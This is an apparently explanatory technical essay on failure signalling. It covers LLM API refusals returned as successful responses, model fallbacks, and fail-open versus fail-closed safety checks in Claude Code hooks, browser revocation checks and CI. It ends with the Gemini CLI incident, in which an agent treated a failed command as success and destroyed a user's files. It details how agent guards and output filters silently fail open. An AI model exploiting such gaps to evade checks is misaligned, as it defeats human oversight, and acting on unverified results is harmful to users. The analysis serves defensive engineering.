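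| Case | Reject unknown qualifiers | Separate message type |
|---|---|---|
| AccuWeather, 2018 | Little help, since the company knew the test flag | Probably prevents it |
| Alaska, 2018 | Helps only if the receiver also rejects a missing flag | Helps if the type comes first in the message |
| Quakebot, 2017 | No help | No help, since the source would have chosen the wrong type |
| Unread `doNotPerform` | Prevents it if the software obeys the rule | An old program misses the prohibition but does not reverse it |

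A separate message type for tests protects carelessly written software, because a program that doesn't recognize "tsunami test" will most likely ignore it, which is the right response. But the separate type also makes the test less thorough. The National Weather Service runs monthly tests to check its distribution systems from end to end, according to its *Public Information Statement 26-25* (2026), and a message that receivers discard at the first step reveals little about whether the later steps work.

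A program should not ignore a prohibition or a cancellation. If a pharmacy's program silently drops an unfamiliar "medication prohibition", nobody orders the drug by mistake, but a patient who already takes it may keep taking it. The program has to report that it could not process the message. The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) has an "Error" message type for this, which tells the sender that a receiver has rejected the message.

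Rejecting a message is also riskier for warnings than for prescriptions. A pharmacist can telephone the doctor about a prescription that the computer refused, but people on a beach may have only minutes to act. For an urgent warning with an unfamiliar qualifier, FHIR's second option is better because it passes the message on and states the doubt in the headline. Tests should have a separate message type by default, with an occasional announced test over the live route to check that it works. Prohibitions need a separate type so that they aren't read as orders, and a mandatory rejection notice so that a rejection doesn't go unnoticed.

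## Safety blocks delivered as successful responses

A language model's refusal can go unnoticed because most providers put it in one field of a reply that is otherwise marked as successful. Similarly, a tsunami test message that loses its "test" label looks like a real warning.

Programs usually reach these models over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. Every HTTP reply begins with a status code, which is the transport status. Codes in the 200s mean the server processed the request, codes in the 400s mean something was wrong with the request, and codes in the 500s mean the server failed. The outcome status, which shows whether the model answered, is further inside the reply.

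### Where Anthropic puts a refusal

Recent Claude models run behind safety classifiers that can stop a request. In Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the reply to such a request has the HTTP status 200 and a body that includes these fields:

```json
{
  "content": [],
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": { "type": "refusal", "category": "cyber" }
}
```

An ordinary answer has the same HTTP status, so a program has to look deeper to tell them apart:

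| Layer of the reply | Refusal | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP status | 200 | 200 |
| `stop_reason` | "refusal" | Usually "end_turn" |
| `stop_details` | Type and, in most cases, a policy category | null |
| `content` | Nothing, or text that breaks off | The answer |

Anthropic tells developers to detect refusals by testing `stop_reason` or the type in `stop_details`, because the other fields can mislead. The category is null when a refusal matches none of the named policy areas. Content can also be empty without a refusal. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes empty replies marked "end_turn", which typically follow a tool result and mean that the model ended its turn. A program that treated every empty reply as a refusal would misclassify these, and it would miss any refusal that came after some text.

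Such late refusals are a particular problem in streaming, where the program receives the answer piece by piece. The stop reason is null when the stream opens and arrives only near the end, so a user may have read half an answer before the program can detect that a classifier stopped it. Anthropic says to discard the partial text. A chat window can delete it, but a voice assistant may already have read it aloud.

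A program that mistakes a refusal's empty reply for an answer and continues the conversation will also get more refusals. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the program must remove or rephrase the refused turn, or clear the history, before it continues.

Some blocks don't use `stop_reason`. Requests that fail Anthropic's input or copyright checks come back as 400 errors. When the model itself declines, the refusal is ordinary text with no flag, so detecting it requires reading the text.

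400 errors are also ambiguous. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists malformed requests and customers' own spending limits under that same number. Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* attributes that message mainly to efforts to stop Claude from reproducing existing material, although the wording sounds like a safety verdict. Retrying can make sense after this error. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, retries once if the filter stops a streamed reply early enough. However, resending a request that a classifier refused to the same model usually produces another refusal.

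Even code written to demonstrate stop reasons can fail to handle a refusal. Anthropic advises developers to check the stop reason every time, and its main example does. But another example on the same page, a function that assembles long answers, requests more text only while the stop reason is "max_tokens", which means the reply reached its length limit. For any other stop reason, it returns the text collected so far. If a classifier refused the third part of an answer, the function would return the first two parts, plus any fragment of the third, as if they were the complete answer.

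### Batches and hosted agents

Anthropic also accepts batches of up to 100,000 requests, which it processes in the background. Each item in a batch gets one of four labels, separate from the stop reason. Anthropic's *Batch processing* defines "succeeded" as "Request was successful", "errored" as an error that prevented a reply, and "canceled" and "expired" as requests that never reached the model. A refused item counts as "succeeded". The sample code for reading results prints "Success!" for every item labeled "succeeded" without checking its stop reason.

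Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, uses similar labels. Anthropic explains that a result marked "success" takes its stop reason from the model's last message, and that reason can be "refusal".

Stop signals are harder to interpret in Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent on its own servers. When an agent stops work, the service sends an "idle" event with a stop reason. Anthropic's *Session event stream* defines "end_turn" as a turn that the agent finished or the user interrupted. But a refused turn can also carry "end_turn", as Anthropic notes in its guidance on refusals, so the program must also check `stop_details` for "refusal". That field can be null on a refused turn, and Anthropic does not say whether this can happen when the stop reason is "end_turn". If it can, a program could not tell a refused turn from a finished one by the event alone.

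Airflow, an open-source scheduler for data jobs, can run both services. For batches, Apache Airflow's *Source code for airflow.providers.anthropic.hooks.anthropic* counts an item as failed only if it errored or expired. A strict setting makes the whole job fail if any item fails, but Apache Airflow's *Anthropic Operators* defines failure there by the same two labels. A batch would therefore pass even if the classifiers refused every item.

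For an agent that starts from a single message, Airflow accepts "end_turn" as success and never reads `stop_details`, so it would miss a refusal marked "end_turn". It would raise an error if the stop reason were "refusal", because it treats unfamiliar stop reasons as signs of unfinished work. The programmers guarded against a similar problem elsewhere in the same file, where Airflow rejects any unrecognized status from its own components. They noted in a comment that "an unrecognized status would otherwise silently succeed", but this kind of check can't catch a refusal that has a recognized stop reason.

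### A nightly batch with 150 refusals

Suppose a company has Claude summarise 10,000 computer-security reports every night, and safety classifiers block 150 of the replies. Of these, 110 are empty and 40 contain the beginning of a summary. For simplicity, assume the other 9,850 are complete.

| What the company counts | Result |
|---|---|
| HTTP errors | 0 |
| Items marked "errored" or "expired" | 0 |
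| Items marked "succeeded" | 10,000 |
| Replies with no text | 110 |
| Replies with the stop reason "refusal" | 150 |

A dashboard that shows either of the first two counts reports no failures for the night. The next step is to save the summaries. The sample in Apache Airflow's *Source code for tests.system.anthropic.example_anthropic_batch* saves the text of every item marked "succeeded", or an empty string if there is no text. This poses little risk in the sample, which asks for one-sentence descriptions of three Pokémon. In the company's batch, the same code would store 110 blanks and 40 fragments as finished summaries, for a total of 150 false passes.

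An analyst may take a blank summary to mean that there was nothing to report. The fragments may do more harm, because a summary that stops after its second sentence can look complete. It might describe a flaw in a login server but break off before the part about attackers already exploiting that flaw. An alarm for blank summaries would detect the 110 blank ones but not the 40 fragments.

The overall refusal rate of 1.5% also understates the damage, because refusals aren't randomly distributed. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless security work can trigger the "cyber" category. If 400 of the reports describe working attacks and 140 of the refusals are for those reports, 35% of the attack reports are lost, but only about 0.1% of the rest.

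The company can fix the saving step by accepting only the stop reason that means a finished answer:

```python
if result.type == "succeeded" and result.message.stop_reason == "end_turn":
    save(result.message)
else:
    set_aside(result)
```

This rule also catches answers that reached the length limit and those marked "pause_turn", which means the model had not finished using its tools. A company that defines its own stopping phrases would have to accept "stop_sequence" too. The rule still lets through refusals that the model wrote as plain text, so somebody should read a sample of the saved summaries. The company can then send the refused items to another Claude model in a new batch.

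### OpenAI, Azure, Google and Amazon

Other providers put their blocks in different places, and two of them use both errors and successful replies.

| Provider | What the safety system did | HTTP status | Where the program can see it | Text returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Classifier refused | 200 | `stop_reason`: "refusal" | None, or a fragment |
| OpenAI (Responses) | Filter stopped the reply | 200 | `incomplete_details.reason`: "content_filter" | Possibly a fragment |
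| OpenAI (Responses) | Model declined | 200 | A separate "refusal" item | The model's explanation |
| Azure OpenAI | Filter blocked the prompt | 400 | `error.code`: "content_filter" | None |
| Azure OpenAI | Filter blocked the output | 200 | `finish_reason`: "content_filter" | Possibly a fragment |
| Azure OpenAI | Filter did not check the output | 200 | An error inside `content_filter_result` | The whole unfiltered answer |
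| Gemini (`generateContent`) | Filter blocked the prompt | 200 | `promptFeedback.blockReason` | None |
| Gemini (`generateContent`) | Filter blocked the output | 200 | `finishReason`: "SAFETY" | Not the blocked content |
| Gemini (Interactions) | Filter blocked the request or output | An error, number not listed | `error.code`, such as "safety" | None in the error |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Classifier refused | 200 | `stop_reason` and `stop_details` | None, or a fragment |

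OpenAI marks a failed reply with an `error` object and an incomplete reply with a reason, such as "content_filter" or a length limit. A program that checks only for `error` will miss replies stopped by the filter. The model's own refusals have a separate type, which OpenAI's *Class ResponseOutputRefusal* describes as containing the model's explanation. A program that looks for this type can detect a refusal more easily than it could in ordinary text.

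Google has built both designs. In `generateContent`, a blocked reply has the same overall format as an answer, and Google directs developers to the fields that show the block. The `promptFeedback` field is empty when the prompt has passed, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. In the Interactions interface, however, Google lists "safety", "blocklist" and nine other kinds of block as error codes. A developer who moves a program from `generateContent` to Interactions has to replace a field check with error handling.

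Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, offers models from several companies. According to AWS, Bedrock keeps Anthropic's format when it serves Claude, and `stop_details` comes in the final `message_delta` event of a stream.

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, runs its own filter on the prompts and outputs of OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft, a prompt that the filter flags as unsafe produces a 400 error, while a filtered output comes back in a normal reply. A developer who tests only with a forbidden prompt will see and handle the error, but may never discover that filtered outputs need a separate check.

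The filter can also fail to check an output. Microsoft's *content filter*, a page of posts from its community forum, includes a case from January 2025. A developer had added a Cantonese term for self-harm to a blocklist because the standard filter did not recognise it. The blocklist stopped prompts that contained the term. But the model could still use it in an answer, in which it wrongly explained the term as a kind of hand-clapping. The reply had these fields (shortened):

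```json
{
  "finish_reason": "stop",
  "content_filter_results": {},
  "content_filter_result": {
    "error": { "message": "The contents are not filtered" }
  }
}
```

"Stop" is the normal ending for a complete answer, so a program that checked only whether `finish_reason` reported filtering would have accepted this reply. The `content_filter_results` field is empty, which a program could easily read as "no problems found", and the error is in a separate field named `content_filter_result`. Azure's filter failed open in this case, since the user received text it had not checked. Another post on the page advises developers to check `finish_reason` for filtering and also confirm that `content_filter_result` contains no error.

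A third post describes a research agent whose runs on Azure sometimes ended as "incomplete" because of "content_filter". The agent searched a company's documents through a tool, and its developer could not tell whether the question, the model's output or one of the documents had triggered the filter, though each cause needs a different fix. Claude's classifiers could cause similar confusion because they check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Anthropic names the policy category in most refusals, but the category doesn't identify the passage that triggered the refusal.

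### Should a refusal be an error?

The case for sending refusals with status 200 has three steps:

1. An HTTP status code reports whether the server processed the request.
2. When a classifier refuses a request, the server has received it, processed it and reached a decision.
3. A refusal is therefore a result, and it belongs inside a successful reply.

Anthropic says that errors indicate failures in processing, while a stop reason tells the developer why the model stopped. It is hard to dispute that a refusal isn't a processing failure, because the system is designed to refuse in that situation. The claim that errors are only for processing failures is weaker. Anthropic's own interface returns 403 when a customer's key lacks permission for something, although the server has understood the request and decided against it. Azure's prompt filter and Google's Interactions interface also report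 deliberate blocks as errors. Returning 200 for a refusal is therefore reasonable, but returning an error would not necessarily be a mistake.

There are also two practical reasons to deliver a safety block as a successful response. In a stream, the server sends its status code before the model has written anything, so if a classifier stops the answer halfway, it is too late to change the 200 into an error code. Error codes can also trigger automatic retries. Anthropic's client library repeats a request up to twice after a server error, so it could send the same forbidden request three times if the refusal had a code in the 500s. Most codes in the 400s do not trigger a retry, so this second reason applies to only some error codes.

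The main objection is that most companies already count HTTP errors, and Anthropic itself warns that monitoring built on error rates "never sees" a refusal. An error also protects developers who have not thought about refusals. In most programming languages, an unhandled error stops the program, whereas a program that ignores a response field keeps running.

Defenders of the design can reply that developers should count refusals separately. Counting them as errors would make the error rate less useful, because a few users who kept sending forbidden requests could set off an alarm about a service that was working normally. Errors can also go unnoticed. Inspect, a model evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, can turn refusals into errors, but the institute's *Fallbacks* warns that an agent program may "swallow" such an error if it handles all errors the same way.

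Inspect's default handling of refusals also shows why an evaluator might want the error. It passes a refused task on for scoring, where the task typically gets zero, the same as one that the model tried and failed. Suppose a model faces 100 hacking tasks, solves 40, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 40%, but it solved 57% of the tasks it attempted. An evaluator who used the 40% to judge how dangerous the model would be without its classifiers would underestimate the danger, perhaps badly if the refused tasks were the most harmful ones. Inspect's `fail_on_refusal` option makes the problem obvious, but with the other settings at their defaults, the first refusal stops the whole evaluation.

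For streamed replies, a field in a successful response is the only workable choice, and using the same field for other replies at least keeps the interface consistent. That reasoning doesn't apply to batches, because nobody reads a batch until it has finished and "succeeded" is Anthropic's own label, not part of HTTP. Anthropic could add "refused" as a fifth label without changing any status code. The company's dashboard would then show 9,850 successes and 150 refusals, and a program that saves only items marked "succeeded" would no longer save the blank and partial replies.

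### When another model answers

A program may also never see a refusal, because Anthropic's interface can retry the refused request on another Claude model and return that model's answer in the same reply. Developers have to enable this, and can either let Anthropic choose the second model according to the policy category or list up to three models to try in order. Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically unless the user turns this off. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered.

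Even after a deliberate block, it can make sense to retry the request on another model. Anthropic explains that it sets safeguards for each model and policy area according to what the model can do, so a less capable model may be allowed to answer a question that a more capable one may not. Some categories of refusal have no recommended second model. If a prompt asks Claude to write out its internal reasoning, for example, the refusal stands and the developer has to change the prompt.

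A program can detect a fallback, but only by checking more than one field. The reply includes the name of the model that produced it, and a list called `usage.iterations` records each attempt.

| What happened | Model named in the reply | `fallback_message` in the list? | Stop reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requested model answered | Requested model | No | Usually "end_turn" |
| It refused and a second model answered | Second model | Yes | Usually "end_turn" |
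| A later turn went straight to the second model | Second model | Yes | Usually "end_turn" |
| Every model refused | Last model tried | Yes | "refusal" |

A program that treats `fallback_message` as proof of an answer would misread the last row, so it must also check the stop reason. The third row occurs because the interface keeps a record for about an hour of which model took over a conversation. It sends later turns directly to that model to avoid paying for another likely refusal. The reply after a refusal contains a "fallback" block that marks the handover, but replies to these later turns have no such block because no model refused them. A program that looks only for the block would attribute those replies to the wrong model.

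If the classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, the second model continues from the text already sent. The user gets one answer written by two models, but the opening event of the stream identifies only the first. The program has to read the fallback block or the final usage record to identify the second.

A fallback can also make a failure look like a block. If the second model is overloaded or the customer has reached its rate limit, the interface returns the original refusal without trying that model. A sudden rise in refusals might therefore be caused by heavy traffic rather than a stricter classifier. The `recommended_model` field is a clue, because in this situation it names a model that the program can try directly.

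Anthropic suggests counting refusals and fallback answers, and raising an alarm when the two counts diverge, to find refusals that no second model answered. But turns that go straight to the second model add fallback answers without adding refusals, so they could hide a gap. Suppose the second model answers eight of ten refusals, and two of those eight conversations then continue for one more turn each. The program counts ten fallback answers and ten refusals, although two users got no answer. Counting the replies whose final stop reason is "refusal" would find those two.

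The program that calls the model can work all this out, but whoever receives the program's output often can't. If a company passes on only the text, its customers don't know that a different model wrote it. The company's own records won't show the change either if the program logs the model it requested instead of the one named in the reply. This matters most when someone has tested and approved a particular model for the job. Developers can limit the fallback list to models that have passed the same tests, but they have to set the list separately for each model call that a tool makes while it runs.

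## What should happen when the safety check itself fails

When a safety check crashes, times out or loses its connection, the program waiting for its result has to decide without it whether to let the action go ahead. A fail-open program allows the action, as Azure did when it delivered an answer that its filter had not checked, while a fail-closed program blocks the action.

Every consumer has one of these defaults, even if nobody chose it. These two rules look equivalent:

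```python
if verdict == "block": stop()
else: proceed()

if verdict == "allow": proceed()
else: stop()
```

A fail-open program and a fail-closed program both respond correctly to "block" and "allow", but when no verdict arrives, the fail-open program proceeds and the fail-closed one stops. A program that waits forever for a verdict is fail-closed in practice, because the action never happens. A program can also ask a person, but it still needs a default in case nobody answers.

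Browser engineers don't all mean the same thing by "soft-fail" and "hard-fail". In *Taxonomy of Browser Behaviors*, a discussion on an internet-standards mailing list, one participant takes soft-fail to mean that the browser continues as if it had received a "good" answer, without telling the user. Another had used it for an error page that the user can click past.

### Approval hooks in Claude Code

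Claude Code lets users attach hooks, which are programs of their own that it runs at set points in a session. A `PreToolUse` hook runs before a tool call, such as a shell command, and can stop it. A company might use one to keep the agent from deleting files on a live server. The hook reports mainly through its exit code:

| Exit code | What happens to the tool call |
|---|---|
| 0 | The usual permission rules decide |
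| 2 | Claude Code stops it and gives Claude the hook's error message |
| Any other, including 1 | It goes on as if the hook had not objected, and the user sees a "hook error" notice |

Most Unix programs report failure with exit code 1, so a programmer could easily end a guard script with `exit 1`, which on its own doesn't block the call. Anthropic warns about this and tells people who want to enforce a policy to use `exit 2`. A hook can also print a structured decision. A valid "deny" blocks the call even if the exit code is 1, and an exit code of 2 blocks it even if the hook printed "allow".

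This default makes more sense for the many hooks that tidy up code, write logs or send notifications, since few users would want the agent to stop because a formatter had crashed. But the exit code of 1 that Claude Code receives doesn't indicate whether the broken hook was a formatter or a safety check.

A hook can also be a web service that receives the details of a tool call and sends back a reply. To stop the call, the service must return a success status (in the 200s) with the denial in the body. Claude Code treats a "403 Forbidden" reply as a broken hook and carries on with the call, though a programmer might expect that status to stop it.

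The meaning of exit code 2 also depends on the event that triggered the hook, which can cause mode confusion. On the `Stop` event, when the agent is about to finish, code 2 makes it continue. This is useful for a hook that requires the tests to pass first, but someone who expects code 2 to halt the agent gets the opposite. Claude Code ends the turn anyway after hooks have prolonged it eight times in a row, though the count resets whenever Claude calls a tool. On `PermissionRequest`, when Claude Code is about to ask the user for permission, code 2 on its own changes nothing.

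### Guards that never started

*Claude Code Hook Exit 127?*, a post by the developer-tools team at the software company Aident under the pen name Mercer, describes a bug report in which eleven `PreToolUse` hooks failed to start throughout a session. According to the post, the path to the scripts contained a space and was unquoted, so the shell looked for a file that didn't exist and returned exit code 127. The tool calls went ahead each time, and the hooks missed 6,865 invocations. This is a second-hand account from a company that sells tools for agents, but the behaviour it describes matches Anthropic's documentation.

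An invocation is one attempt to run one hook, so there were probably far fewer unguarded tool calls than invocations. If all eleven hooks applied to every call, there would be about 624 unguarded calls. Mercer does not report how many of those calls the hooks would have stopped, or whether any did harm. Claude Code's `/hooks` menu still listed such hooks as configured, which a user could mistake for evidence that they worked.

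Whether a broken guard blocks anything can depend on the language its author used:

| Fault in the hook | Exit code | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| The shell can't find the script | 127 | Tool call goes ahead |
| Syntax error in a Python script | 1 | Tool call goes ahead |
| Syntax error in a Bash script | 2 | Claude Code stops the tool call |
| The script exceeds its time limit | None | Tool call goes ahead |

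Bash also uses exit code 2 for syntax errors. yurukusa's *7 Common Hook Mistakes* warns that a typo in a Bash hook can therefore block every tool, including the one the agent needs to read the faulty script. People also misread these codes. A tutorial by The Prompt Shelf says that a Python syntax error makes hooks block every operation, but under Anthropic's rule it blocks nothing. The tutorial also advises readers to keep non-zero codes for deliberate blocks. A reader who followed that advice and chose 1 would have a hook that never blocks anything.

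A success can also be mistaken for a failure. *False "Hook Error" labels cause Claude to prematurely end turns*, a user's bug report, describes a version of Claude Code that showed "hook error" after every hook, including those that had succeeded. The user believed that the model was treating these labels as real failures and stopping work early as a result.

### Choosing to block on failure

Anthropic has since added a setting, `onFailure`, that can make a hook fail closed. When it is set to "block", Claude Code stops the tool call if the hook can't start, runs out of time, prints an invalid decision or exits with a code other than 0 or 2. For a web service, a lost connection or a status outside the 200s also stops the call.

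Without the setting, most failed hooks still let the action through. One exception is Windows without Git Bash, a command-line program that comes with Git for Windows, where a failed `PreToolUse` hook can block the call by default. Installing Git for Windows later makes the same hook fail open, even if nobody has changed the hook or its settings.

`onFailure` has no effect on the `Stop` event. Blocking `Stop` would send Claude back to work, and Anthropic points out that Claude can't repair a hook that won't run.

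Developers who build agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK can write hooks as functions inside their own programs. Anthropic sets a different default for each event if such a function doesn't answer in time:

| What was about to happen | If the function times out |
|---|---|
| A tool call | Blocked |
| Claude receives a user's prompt | Blocked |
| A switch to another model | Blocked |
| The agent stops | The agent stops |
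| A session starts | It starts without the function's output |

Anthropic blocks the model switch when a hook doesn't respond because that hook "hasn't approved the switch". The same reasoning would apply to a hook that crashes, but a function that crashes before a tool call doesn't block the call by default. A shell script that times out doesn't block it either. These differences don't depend on how dangerous the tool call is, so a developer has to look up each case.

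On 3 November 2026, Anthropic extended `onFailure` to these functions. If the installed copy of Claude Code is too old to support the setting, the agent reports an error at startup and does not run. Otherwise, the old version could ignore the setting, and the guard would only appear to be fail-closed. The rule for unknown modifiers in health records follows the same principle. `onFailure` can't help if the function catches its own error and returns an empty answer, because Claude Code treats that as "no opinion".

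The fail-closed setting also can't help if the agent never tries to run the hook. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a user of Cursor, another coding agent, reports that they marked several hooks as fail-closed on Windows and none of them ran. Trying a harmless action that the guard should refuse is a better test than checking the list of configured hooks.

Some products have separate defaults for different kinds of failure. Cisco AI Defense's *Fail modes* describes a guard that sends an agent's actions to a gateway for a verdict. One setting, `DEFENSECLAW_FAIL_MODE`, covers faulty responses, and another covers a gateway that doesn't respond. If an administrator sets only the first to "closed", the guard will still allow every action, with a warning, whenever the gateway is unreachable. Cisco keeps the settings separate on purpose so that a team can tolerate network trouble without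 accepting faulty responses, but an administrator could take the name "fail mode" to cover both.

### Skipped jobs on GitHub

GitHub counts a required check as satisfied when a condition causes its job to be skipped, which is a fail-open default. It treats a "neutral" result the same way.

Pantsbuild's *Skipping GitHub Actions jobs without breaking branch protection* (2022) describes how the team behind Pants, a tool for building software, tried to save time on changes that touched only documentation. The team planned to require a small job called "Merge OK", with one version for documentation and another for code. But a change to the code would skip the documentation version, and GitHub would count that skipped job as successful, so the team couldn't rely on the job's status directly.

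GitHub recommends adding the condition `always()` to required jobs that depend on other jobs, so that they run regardless of how those jobs ended. The required job must then check the earlier results and fail if any of them is unacceptable. If it finishes without checking, it reports success and hides any earlier failure.

CircleCI's postponed plan to report skipped jobs as successes shows why no single default suits every skipped job. CircleCI uses "skipped" for jobs that could not run because an earlier job had failed, and for jobs that asked for too many machines at once. Blocking the merge is sensible in those cases. But if a job was skipped because the change only fixed a spelling mistake in a manual, blocking the merge wastes time. Any single default for "skipped" will therefore either block some harmless changes or let through some that should have been blocked.

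### Browsers and revoked certificates

The longest-running argument about failing open concerns website certificates. If someone steals a site's cryptographic key, the authority that issued the certificate can revoke it before it expires. Browsers used to check for this by asking the authority's server, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). If the server didn't answer, browsers accepted the certificate.

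*Handling OCSP check failures* (Tiemann, 2010), part of a discussion about Firefox, quotes a participant, Robin Alden, who said that treating a failed check like a successful one is "not a feature, it's a vulnerability". Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, agreed that the check gave little protection but thought that failing closed would be worse. His blog post *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014) gives several reasons. Network faults are common. Hotel Wi-Fi often requires guests to log in on a page that needs a certificate, while blocking the server needed to check that certificate. And if browsers insisted on an answer, a breakdown at one certificate authority could make many websites unreachable.

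agwa.name's *Google OCSP is down* describes an outage of the server that reports whether Google's own certificates have been revoked. Edge, Safari and Firefox failed open, letting users connect when the browsers got no valid response, and Chrome didn't query the server. According to Dark Reading's *Solving The SSL Certificate-Revocation Checking Shortfall*, browser makers also had a commercial reason to fail open, because they feared that users would abandon the first browser to fail closed for a less strict one.

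Someone who can misuse a stolen key can usually also stop the browser from getting an answer, so the check fails in the cases it was meant to catch. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Even successful checks delayed users, taking about 0.3 seconds at the median and nearly a second on average, and revealed to the certificate authority which sites people were visiting.

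### The case for failing closed

The general argument for failing closed has four premises, and each is open to an objection:

1. *The check exists because some of the actions it examines are dangerous.* This is true of a guard, but much of what runs alongside an agent is there for convenience. A formatter that fails closed stops useful work and prevents no harm.

2. *When the check fails, nobody knows whether this action is one of the dangerous ones.* Not knowing about one action is different from knowing nothing. If only one action in a million is dangerous and the check fails at random, the action is almost certainly fine.

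3. *Letting a dangerous action through does more harm than stopping a safe one.* This usually holds for a single pair of actions. But a fail-closed check may stop thousands of safe actions for each dangerous one, and their combined cost can be larger.

4. *A stopped action can wait until the check works again.* A file deletion can wait, but a tsunami warning can't. Ariane 5 was lost after its navigation units shut themselves down. People who lose patience with a guard may also switch it off, and then it protects nobody even when it is working.

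The objection to the last premise is the most serious, because no estimate of the danger helps if stopping is also dangerous. The other objections are about quantities when stopping is safe, so rough numbers are often enough to settle them.

### A rule for deciding

Suppose a check has failed. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, given that the check failed. *H* is the harm it would do, and *B* is the cost of stopping a harmless action. Going ahead has an expected cost of *p·H*. Stopping costs nothing if the action was harmful and *B* if it wasn't, which gives an expected cost of *(1−p)·B*. It is therefore better to stop when

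*p·H > (1−p)·B*

or, rearranged, when *p > B/(B+H)*.

Suppose a coding agent has access to a company's live database, and the safety check on its commands crashes. If one command in 1,000 would destroy data, at a cost of $50,000, and a needless stop takes up $2 of an engineer's time, then running a command without the check has an expected cost of $50, while stopping costs just under $2. Stopping would still be cheaper if only one command in 20,000 were destructive.

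When a browser can't reach a revocation server, blocking the page costs more on average than loading it. Suppose one connection in 10 million involves a stolen key, the victim would lose $5,000, and a page that needlessly fails to load costs its visitor 10 cents. The expected cost of loading the page is a twentieth of a cent, so blocking it costs about 200 times as much.

Both calculations assume that the check fails at random. If so, a failure reveals nothing about the action, and *p* equals the ordinary share of harmful actions, *r*. But suppose the check fails on a fraction *f₁* of harmful actions and *f₀* of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule,

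*p/(1−p) = r/(1−r) × f₁/f₀*

An adversary who can make the check fail will do so when it helps, which pushes *f₁* towards 1. If the check fails on 1% of harmless actions, the odds of harm after a failure rise a hundredfold:

| Case | Chance of harm, *p* | Going ahead, *p·H* | Stopping, *(1−p)·B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, random failures | 0.1% | $50 | $2.00 |
| Agent, adversary causes failures | About 9% | About $4,550 | $1.82 |
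| Browser, random failures | 1 in 10 million | $0.0005 | $0.10 |
| Browser, adversary causes failures | About 1 in 100,000 | $0.05 | $0.10 |

The more reliable a check is in ordinary use, the more suspicious its failure should be. If the browser's check failed on only 0.1% of harmless connections, the expected cost of going ahead after a failure would be about 50 cents, and stopping would cost less.

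The browser's third and fourth rows still support going ahead when the check fails. But if the adversary can always make it fail, a fail-open check stops no attacks and only adds delay, so it isn't worth keeping. Langley drew this conclusion for Chrome. By the same reasoning, a fail-open check is worthwhile where the adversary has no such influence. His example is a signed program sent by email. The sender usually can't control the victim's connection to the authority, so the check will still catch many revoked signatures.

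The rule treats each action separately, which understates the case for stopping when a fault persists. In the session that Mercer describes, the hooks would have failed on every call until somebody corrected the path. If there were 624 calls and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destructive, the chance of at least one destructive call would be *1 − 0.999⁶²⁴*, or about 46%. A fail-closed guard would have stopped the first call, and someone would probably have fixed the path within minutes. The fail-open hooks also showed error notices, but the work continued, so nobody had to act on them.

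These amounts are guesses, and an estimate of *p* may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A tenfold error wouldn't change the answer for the agent under random failures, where the two sides differ by a factor of 25, but it easily could for a browser with an active adversary.

### Changing the check instead of the default

Browser makers eventually found a way to make fewer live revocation checks. From 2012, Chrome began sending its users a list of important revoked certificates in advance, so it didn't have to request their status when connecting. An attacker would have to block a victim's updates continuously from the time of the revocation, which is much harder than interfering with a single check. The list was incomplete because it had to stay small.

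Firefox now keeps a fuller set of revocation data locally, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025). From version 142, it no longer sends live queries about domain-validated certificates, for which an authority confirms only that the applicant controls the web address. Mozilla made this change mainly for privacy. The browser still needs a default for when its local data is out of date, but that should happen much less often than a server failing to answer.

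A reliable backup check is another way to avoid the choice. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier on Anthropic's servers normally reviews tool calls so the user doesn't have to approve each one. In some set-ups, Claude Code used to fall back on a built-in classifier when the server couldn't check a call. Anthropic changed this on 6 November 2026 for users who have turned off telemetry or feature flags, including those who connect through certain gateways. For these users, Claude Code now asks for approval or denies the call, though they can restore the old behaviour.

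Permissions that expire can also make failing closed less disruptive. Langley suggested certificates that last only a few days, which would make most revocation unnecessary. Suppose a site's certificate lasts seven days and the site renews it every three. If the authority's server breaks down just before a renewal, the site can keep running for another four days while someone repairs the server. If someone steals the site's key and the authority refuses to renew the certificate, the key becomes useless within a week, without the browser having to check whether the certificate has been revoked.

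## Language-model agents that take failed or partial results as good

A fail-closed rule works only if something detects the failure. When a language-model agent runs a command, it usually has to detect failures itself by reading the output. If it mistakes a failed command for a successful one, it continues with steps that depend on the command having worked.

### How Gemini CLI lost a user's files

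In July 2025, a product manager called Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, on a Windows computer. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move that folder's files to a new one called "anuraag_xyz project". Slashdot reports that he looked for the new folder on his desktop and couldn't find it. After several failed searches, the agent told him the files were gone.

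In the usual explanation, the agent's command to create the folder failed and the agent moved the files anyway. If the destination is an existing folder, the Windows `move` command puts the file inside it. Otherwise, it treats the destination as a new name for the file. With three files, the result could look like this:

| Command | If the folder exists | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Move `a.txt` to "project" | The folder holds `a.txt` | `a.txt` becomes a file called "project" |
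| Move `b.txt` to "project" | The folder holds both files | `b.txt` replaces that file |
| Move `c.txt` to "project" | The folder holds all three | `c.txt` replaces it, and only its contents survive |

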